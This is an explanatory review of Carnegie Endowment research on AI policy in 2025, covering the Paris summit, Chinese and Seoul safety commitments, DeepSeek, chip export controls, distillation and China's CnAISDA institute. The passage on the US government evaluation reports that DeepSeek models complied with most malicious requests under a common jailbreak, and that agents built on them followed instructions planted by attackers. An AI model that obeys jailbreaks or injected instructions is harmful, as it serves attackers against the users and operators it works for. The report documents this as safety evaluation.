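# The Carnegie Endowment's work on AI in 2025

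## Carnegie's AI researchers and the Paris AI Action Summit

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington, with centres abroad. In 2025 its researchers wrote a good deal about artificial intelligence, including the AI Action Summit that France hosted in February, the sudden prominence of the Chinese company DeepSeek, a new Chinese body for AI safety, and the Trump administration's change of American AI policy. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the views in these publications are those of the individual writers.

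Most of this work came from two programs in Washington. The Technology and International Affairs Program studies the governance and large-scale risks of new technologies, and the Asia Program supplies regional specialists. Together they run a China AI Initiative, co-directed by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page, its China work is based on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Sheehan, a senior fellow in the Asia Program, studies China's AI industry and the origins of its regulations. Singer, a fellow in the technology program, works on US–China relations over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He also convenes "Track 2" dialogues, unofficial meetings at which American and Chinese experts can talk without committing their governments. This kind of access provides information that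 no public document records, though readers have to take some of it on trust. Sam Winter-Levy, also in the technology program, writes on AI and national security. Raluca Csernatoni, at Carnegie Europe in Brussels, studies European defence and emerging technology.

Carnegie had also taken part in the diplomacy that its researchers were now assessing. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2023), Carnegie's president at the time of that first AI summit, wrote that staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes. They had argued for an international panel of scientists and for testing models before release, and had helped sketch out an AI institute. Cuéllar was describing his own institution's work and had good reason to emphasize its influence.

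### The summits before Paris

The British government opened the series with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attendance was limited to 100 people from 30 countries. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body charged with reducing AI risks, often by testing models. A state with its own evaluators need not rely on a developer's word about what a new model can do. Cuéllar expected these two institutes to be the first in a global network, but he thought the support for a scientific panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was even more important. The panel would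 report on what advanced models can do and what dangers they pose.

At the second summit, in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024, twenty-seven countries and the EU, this time without China, agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk before the third summit, in France, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments. Among other voluntary promises, each company said it would publish, by the same deadline, a safety framework explaining how it identifies severe risks and what it will do about them.

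### What Paris produced

France enlarged the summit and shifted its focus away from safety. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented plans worth €200 billion for Europe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while discussion of the first International AI Safety Report, the work of Bengio's panel, took place in a back room. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's self-described counterpart to the AISIs, also launched on the sidelines.

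The list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published under the final statement has 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, though other counts differ by a few. The statement's priorities are wide access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability and international cooperation. Its concrete steps are a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories on jobs, and an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. On safety, the signatories commend the two earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, which is weak diplomatic language. The statement does not include the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

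The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. Caroli reports that the US government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that American officials had asked for a text that did not mention existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. France's final version leaves out existential risk but keeps sustainability and several references to the UN.

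Vice President JD Vance set out the American position in a speech on the second day, three weeks after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance began, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he would talk about AI opportunity instead. He argued that American AI should remain the world's standard and other countries' first choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it takes off, and that AI must stay free of ideological bias. He also said the administration would make sure AI creates jobs. Vance then criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its data-protection law, and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American companies.

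### Pouget's advice to France

More than six months earlier, Hadrien Pouget (2024), then an associate fellow in Carnegie's technology program, had anticipated the change of subject in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. His main evidence was a report by the French government's AI commission, which was led by the same person who was organising the summit. The commission largely dismissed frontier risks as hype and suspected that talk of them served to justify barriers to entry that would protect the big American companies from competition. As an example, it cited an American rule that required providers of computing power to report when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw the rule as a way to slow down foreign AI and assist economic espionage. Pouget pointed out that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI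 companies.

Pouget had no objection to France wanting a different agenda. Many countries worry most about missing out on AI, so a message of openness and innovation could win support. But Pouget argued that France first had to convince others that it was not just protecting its own would-be champions, such as the start-up Mistral. It also needed to give its own account of the risks and explain why open development was the better answer to them. The commission had made a start on that account with concentrated power, disrupted labour markets and the loss of languages and cultures. Going back on what France had already signed would only antagonise allies.

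France got its following, and the Paris statement takes up several of the risks on that list, including market concentration, work and linguistic diversity. There is less evidence of the honing. Caroli counted few concrete actions. Pouget had warned of something close to both the British complaint about a lack of clarity and the verdict in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, which accused Macron of turning the meeting into a showcase for Mistral and other French firms.

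The forecast about allies was half right. Britain did not sign partly because the text did too little on security, while the United States did not sign for nearly the opposite reason. Pouget was writing while Joe Biden was president and assumed that Washington would keep sponsoring the frontier-risk agenda, an assumption that the election of November 2024 overturned. Many in the field made the same mistake, and Ó hÉigeartaigh admits he underestimated how fast priorities were shifting. The turn towards development has lasted. Nawar reports in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries including the United States and China endorsed a strictly voluntary declaration under the banner "AI for All".

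### Singer's case for convergence between companies

Singer (2025) wrote *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* on January 28, about a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Singer argued that Chinese models were now close enough to the frontier for their risks to matter outside China. Washington and Beijing had agreed on almost nothing about frontier AI except that a human must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but companies in both countries had made similar promises. In Singer's view, if more Chinese firms joined the Seoul Commitments in Paris and published safety frameworks, the companies would have provisional rules in place that could serve until governments set permanent ones.

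The Chinese promises are the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. Singer's article and other Carnegie texts speak sometimes of sixteen companies and sometimes of seventeen, and both numbers are correct. Seventeen signed, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. One of the seventeen, Zhipu, had already signed in Seoul, which leaves sixteen newcomers. (The original Seoul list happens to have sixteen names as well.)

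The table sets the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) beside the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialists before a release or update; for large models, stress on reliability in fields such as health care, finance and law |
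| Transparency | Public reports on capabilities, limits and suitable uses; a safety framework by the French summit; more detail for home governments | Public information on capabilities, limits and risks; disclosure of safety measures; no framework, no deadline |
| Internal organisation | Clear roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams for AI safety |
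| Red lines | Thresholds of intolerable risk; no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | "Risk baselines" that companies define; no rule about what follows if a model crosses them |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights, the parameters of a trained model | Protection of training and user data, defences against tampering with data, regular penetration tests, incident response |
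| Open source | No provision | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |

The first three rows support Singer's claim. The fourth shows the most important difference, because a company could comply with the whole Chinese text and still release a model that its own thorough testing had found dangerous. Singer noted this difference and attributed it to Beijing's wish to signal that it embraced AI after the crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, since red lines might have looked like overregulation.

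Singer argues that the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul text because the two documents overlap in content and some of the wording is identical. China had also announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Singer sees a habit of giving an idea Chinese roots, in the Party's vocabulary, before joining the international version. Singer adds that the creators of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before that summit, so the firms at least knew of them. This evidence makes borrowing likely but doesn't prove it, since red-teaming and public documentation were common practice by then and two groups of drafters could have included them independently.

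The promises matter more than their wording suggests because of who sponsored them. The industry alliance behind them takes guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the think tank that announced them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the ministry. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and a pledge of industry self-discipline, which later formed the basis of binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Voluntary commitments from this alliance may therefore be an early draft of regulation.

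### What the signatories did next

Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the Seoul list. MLex (2025) found their names, along with those of the American firms Nvidia and Magic, in an update that the British government posted on February 7, three days before the summit opened. Both Chinese companies had already signed the Chinese text, so their joining did not increase the number of Chinese companies that had made promises. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei did not join the list.

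Singer's hope for the frameworks fared worse. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, showed twelve of the twenty signatories with a published framework. The twelve did not include Mistral, which is based in the host country, or any of the three Chinese signatories. Two months earlier, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) had likewise stated that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. It also noted that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of the Chinese commitments in July 2025. In an unsigned comment under the article, a reader called this misleading, saying that the second round was only a work plan and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the first. That may be so, but it doesn't change the finding about frameworks.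 In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no frameworks at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Western companies have published more, but their documents bind them only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* graded twelve of them and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 percent, three times the median. The red lines, which were the one thing that clearly set the Seoul commitments apart from the Chinese text, have also weakened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model comes near a red line, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Chinese and Western companies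 have therefore converged in a sense, but on weaker commitments than Singer had in mind.

Singer's point about the ministry has held up better. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese frontier labs as treating safety mainly as a matter of compliance, so the state's wishes matter more than any pledge. The alliance has meanwhile led another set of commitments with thirteen companies, this time on AI agents, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. But the Asia Society found that regulators still focus far more on information security and political content than on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so the move from pledges to regulation that Singer thought possible has not yet happened for frontier risks.

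### Csernatoni on deregulation in Europe

Voluntary promises matter less where legislation already binds companies, which in early 2025 was chiefly in the European Union, under its AI Act. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, published in May, Csernatoni (2025) argued that the EU was giving ground under pressure from competitors and Washington, and cited Vance's speech as part of that pressure. The chief example is the proposed AI liability directive, which the European Commission withdrew in its 2025 work program. While the AI Act controls which systems may enter the market, the directive would have dealt with harm afterwards. Its presumption of causality would have relieved victims of part of the burden of proving how an AI system had injured them.

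Csernatoni argues that this weakens democratic oversight in two ways. Removing rules reduces the public's ability to check powerful companies and government surveillance, and the Commission overrode the European Parliament, which had debated and supported the directive. Csernatoni also disputes that rules are what holds Europe back. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has 2 percent. Csernatoni recommends public investment, European digital infrastructure, and clearer rules for AI with both civilian and military uses.

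Other observers thought the new direction was an improvement. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed the speech in Paris as a rejection of precautionary regulation. A commentary from the development platform eTrade for all praised the summit for a different reason, its turn from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, market power and the public good. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also welcomed the shift away from existential threats but judged the summit a missed opportunity overall. Csernatoni could agree with much of the eTrade for all commentary, since concentrated corporate power is also a main subject of Csernatoni's paper.

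Csernatoni's main disagreement with R Street is over whether regulation or a lack of money holds Europe back more. The investment figures cannot settle this, because strict rules may be one reason investors stay away. Csernatoni partly concedes that Europe's reputation for regulation, deserved or not, deters founders and investors. The liability directive is also an awkward example because it never took effect. Europeans missed out on a possible new protection, but the EU's general product liability rules remained in place.

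## DeepSeek, chip export controls and China's swings between growth and control

DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. On January 28, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, answered questions about the turmoil.

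R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach the previous September with o1, and Sheehan judged R1 to be roughly as good. Surprisingly, DeepSeek had a first version ready a couple of months after o1 came out, much faster than Chinese companies had caught up with earlier American models, and it let anyone download the result for free. It also claimed to have trained the model for less than $6 million on about 2,000 chips. Winter-Levy noted that Meta had used more than 16,000 chips for its latest system and spent roughly ten times as much.

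Investors concluded that the world might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Sheehan thought it could also need more, because cheaper models might increase total demand for AI. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by the time CSIS published its paper.

### What the $6 million paid for

The cost figure comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the general-purpose model from which it built R1. According to CSIS, training took 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which at an estimated $2 per hour comes to $5.576 million. This is what renting the chips for one training run would have cost. It excludes the cost of buying the chips, the data centres, the salaries of a large technical team and earlier experiments.

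Estimates of the full cost are far higher but less certain. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone. It also estimated that they had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including 10,000 H100s, which US rules had never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. DeepSeek maintained that it had trained on H800s, and that claim has technical support, since many of its improvements compensate for slow connections between chips, the H800's main weakness.

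DeepSeek's efficiency was still real. American researchers soon reproduced some of its results, and it still compares well with Meta when only training runs are counted. CSIS argues that the gain was roughly on trend. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. American companies put such savings into more capable models, so their spending kept rising. On this view, someone was bound to make a model as cheap as V3 at about that time, and the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory did it.

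### Did the chip controls fail?

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Winter-Levy disagreed with the many commentators who took R1 as proof that the policy had failed. He first pointed out that DeepSeek had acquired most of its chips while selling them to China was still legal, because the controls had little effect before October 2023.

CSIS explains why the original controls had so little effect. They covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips, so Nvidia could avoid them by lowering the connection speed. It could do this to its existing A100 by blowing fuses on the finished chip, and it made the H800 from the H100 in a similar way, with some redesign. Both versions were nearly as good as the originals. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by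 December 2022 but didn't close the gap until October 2023.

Winter-Levy then argued that efficiency does not remove the need for chips. A company with more chips can run more experiments, generate more data and serve more users, and DeepSeek's own chief executive had called access to computing power the company's main obstacle. Building one impressive model takes much less computing power than supplying AI to billions of people. Since Nvidia's newest chips were only beginning to reach American data centres, the American lead could grow again.

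Winter-Levy concluded that R1 had discredited the most optimistic argument for the controls, that they could stop China from training any highly capable model. R1 did not undermine the more modest argument that they could slow the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and armed forces. Even slowing that spread depended on Washington acting against smuggling, which was one purpose of the AI diffusion rule, the Biden administration's last-minute framework for worldwide chip sales.

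A day later Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took the opposing view. It argued that engineers with almost unlimited computing power have little reason to use it carefully, and that the controls had pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Once China could make its own leading chips, the article reasoned, it would have both the chips and the methods, and in the meantime American companies were losing sales. The article also pointed to a black market in chips and to Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power in other countries without owning chips. It recommended investment at home and light regulation instead.

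The two sides agree on more than it seems. Sheehan also thought that DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a result of the controls, and the workarounds for slow connections fit that explanation well. But the controls backfired only if Chinese laboratories are better off with fewer chips, and DeepSeek's chief executive plainly didn't think so. DeepSeek also published its methods, and American companies with far more hardware were soon adapting them. Winter-Levy has the better argument on the overall effect. However, the modest case is weak in one respect. It is very hard to refute, because whatever China achieves, a defender can answer that it would have achieved more without the controls.

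### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government published its own comparison of DeepSeek and American models on September 30, 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June, tested three DeepSeek models (R1, a May update of R1, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

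The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 percent less, on average, than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, so within eight months DeepSeek had lost the price advantage that frightened investors in January. When tested with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which promise red-teaming, nine months earlier.

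CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and promotes American AI abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign models. This is a reason to look for independent replication, but not to dismiss differences as large as 94 to 8. The performance gap fits Winter-Levy's expectation that the American lead might widen, but it cannot show that chips were the cause, since the companies also differ in staff, data and money.

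### From the H20 to the H200

Winter-Levy did not expect the Trump administration to respond to a Chinese breakthrough by letting China buy more advanced American chips, but cautioned that nobody could yet tell whether security hawks or exporters would have more influence.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 rules, which halted its sale. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump went much further and said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a far more powerful chip previously barred from export to China. In January 2026 the government began to review applications case by case. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved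 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, attributes the H200 decision to the summit and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

The forecast was wrong about the outcome. Winter-Levy had doubted only that a Chinese breakthrough would lead to such a step, and the immediate causes were a trade negotiation and corporate lobbying. But the forecast would have led readers in January 2025 to expect tighter limits than the ones that followed.

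Few people on either side of the debate expected Beijing to refuse the chips. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal". China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of the chips Washington allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

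Chinese companies still want the chips badly. In late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price of a year earlier. This supports Winter-Levy's claim that computing power would remain scarce and valuable after R1. But Beijing is now causing part of the scarcity, and that part can't fairly be counted as a success or a failure of American controls.

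Washington has moved against the rental of computing power, nearly two years after Brookings described this loophole in January 2025. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports a rule of November 16 that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. The government now also requires additional licensing for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other places where it sees a high risk of diversion.

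### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips through distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it as training data. The practice is common worldwide and legal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

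Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early case, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described a more systematic version of this method in April 2025.

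American officials complained about distillation at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. Chinese representatives defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them.

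Sources still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. All three are anonymous, and the documents show that the practice is widespread but not how much it improves performance. CSIS had already rejected the idea that theft and propaganda explained DeepSeek's success, since others had reproduced its methods. But if the US official is even partly right, the Brookings argument is weaker, because some of what looked like ingenuity under scarcity was borrowed from companies with plenty of chips. Chip controls would also be less effective than Winter-Levy supposed, because they do not stop Chinese developers from querying American models.

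### The theory of four eras

In the January interview Sheehan also suggested that DeepSeek's success could cause trouble for Chinese AI companies. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Beijing believed it had caught up with the United States and felt free to be hard on its technology companies. ChatGPT shook that belief, and Beijing eased regulation. If R1 restored Beijing's confidence, the government might tighten control again.

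In July, Singer and Sheehan (2025) developed this into a theory in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, adding the economy as a second factor. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and growth is sound, and loosens it when it feels behind and needs growth. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Beijing's view of its own AI | Example of policy | Economic figure |
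|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | A national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with little regulation | China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rises from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Level, perhaps ahead | Rules that make recommendation algorithms promote "positive energy" | GDP grows 8.4% in 2021 |
| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again | Interim Measures on generative AI, in a softened final version | GDP grows 3.1% in 2022 |
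| "Crossroads Era", since early 2025 | At the frontier | Compulsory labels on AI-generated content | Venture funding for AI start-ups falls by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 |

The Interim Measures are the best evidence for the theory. The April 2023 draft would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final July text adopted many of their suggestions. The economic planning agency signed it second, after the internet regulator, and in China the order of signatures indicates influence.

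In 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan, the two factors moved in opposite directions for the first time. Leaders were confident about AI, but the economy was weak and private investors were pulling back. State-owned companies and local governments, many of them deep in debt, took the lead in using DeepSeek's models. A lack of advanced chips may also have delayed DeepSeek's next model. The theory gives no clear prediction for this combination, and Singer and Sheehan said that Beijing had become harder to predict. But they said more control would probably follow if the economy improved.

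### How well the theory holds up

Singer and Sheehan fitted the theory to three past periods after the fact, and even those periods fit less neatly than the summary suggests. From 2017 to 2020, growth was steady at around 6.5 percent while Beijing thought it was behind in AI, so the two factors predicted different policies then too. The crackdown began in 2020, when the pandemic had cut growth to 2.3 percent. In both cases, only confidence in technology predicts the policy. Perhaps the economy matters less than the theory claims. If so, policy should have turned fairly clearly toward control in the years since R1.

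There are also rival explanations. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 also hit private tutoring and other businesses that had nothing to do with AI, at a time when Xi was consolidating power. Singer and Sheehan themselves suggest that the easing after 2022 may partly reflect the nature of chatbots, because a chatbot's forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

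It would count against the theory if China imposed strict new rules when its leaders believed it was behind, or regulated lightly for several years while confidence and growth were both high. Testing this requires a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the policies, such as leaders' speeches or the gap between Chinese and American models on benchmarks. Otherwise, one could treat any new restriction as proof that Beijing felt confident.

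Since R1, China has both promoted AI and introduced new controls on it. The regulator had published a draft of the labelling rules a year before they took effect in September 2025, and before R1 existed, so they may not signal renewed control. The "AI+" initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy, was little more than a slogan when Singer and Sheehan wrote. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, turned it into a plan that aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70 percent adoption by 2027. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality. Providers would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to step in when a user talks of suicide. California had passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn, so worry about vulnerable users explains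 these rules at least as well as confidence does.

China's restrictions on what crosses its borders are stronger evidence of a turn to control. By mid-2025 authorities in Zhejiang were reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees had handed in their passports. The limits on H200 imports are meant to make China independent of American suppliers, but they hold back companies that are short of computing power. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports outright, including AI models trained on Chinese "core data".

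The timing of China's proposed export controls fits the theory. Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, reported in July that Beijing was considering them, shortly after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had won a benchmark comparison. But the draft leaves a good deal of room for business. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it does not cover foreign customers who use Chinese models over the internet, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. Beijing might also have wanted export controls of its own after being subject to them for four years, however confident it felt.

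## China's AI safety institute: the study of CnAISDA

Most of the AI rules China adopted between 2021 and 2025 concern information, such as what an algorithm may recommend or what a chatbot may say about politics. CnAISDA, which debuted on the sidelines of the Paris summit, focuses instead on the danger that a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen or could escape human control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) was the first detailed study of the institute.

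The paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents. These are good evidence of who took part and the order of events, but weaker evidence of why China's leaders agreed. Party documents give the approved position and leave out the argument that came before it, and people who helped build an institution are likely to think well of their part in it. The paper also appeared only four months after the launch, when CnAISDA had done very little that anyone could study.

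An earlier, independent article by Meinhardt and Webster, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, contains much the same findings. It appeared on February 6, 2025, five days before the launch event, and was written for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. They found that CnAISDA had a website only in English, gave no sign of who was in charge, and described itself as "representing China" in dealings with similar bodies abroad.

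### A network that speaks for China abroad

The British and American institutes test models, for example to see whether they can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The British institute also works on "safety cases", structured arguments for why a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA did none of this itself. Its main function was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other safety institutes. This was a change, because Beijing traditionally prefers to discuss such matters at the United Nations.

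CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, research teams or dedicated staff of its own, while Britain gave its institute £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff.

CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that announced the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. Several members test models for problems ranging from output that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

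Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. According to Singer and colleagues, this arrangement had a particular advantage in China, where several institutions wanted the role, because the government did not have to choose between them. It is unclear why the China Center for Information Industry Development is a member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and has had little to do with AI. It may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development among so many people concerned with safety, but these are guesses.

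CnAISDA's tie to the government was also unclear. Its best-known advocate wrote that it had government support, without saying which part of the government. Singer and colleagues thought the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. That October, Elmgren and colleagues reported that one of the commission's officials had publicly confirmed the government's backing, but this does not settle whom CnAISDA answers to. The ambiguity may suit the Chinese government, which can let CnAISDA speak for China without being bound by what it says.

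### The people behind it

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's founders policy entrepreneurs, people who use their expertise and connections to get an idea adopted as policy. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and trains many of the country's best students at Tsinghua. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about existential risk. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, he said that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI.

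Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held security talks with American think tanks. She has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her when the paper appeared. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility of AI causing human extinction.

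Between them they had scientific prestige, access to the State Council and diplomatic experience. They had also held these views for years. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, and Xue chaired the advisory body that issued the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which call for AI to always remain under human control.

### From ethical norms to Paris

The norms had little immediate effect on regulation, which still focused on political content. AI safety then gained standing in China through contact with foreign scientists. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bletchley summit that November introduced the AI safety institute as a new kind of institution, and some of the Chinese experts wanted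 one for China.

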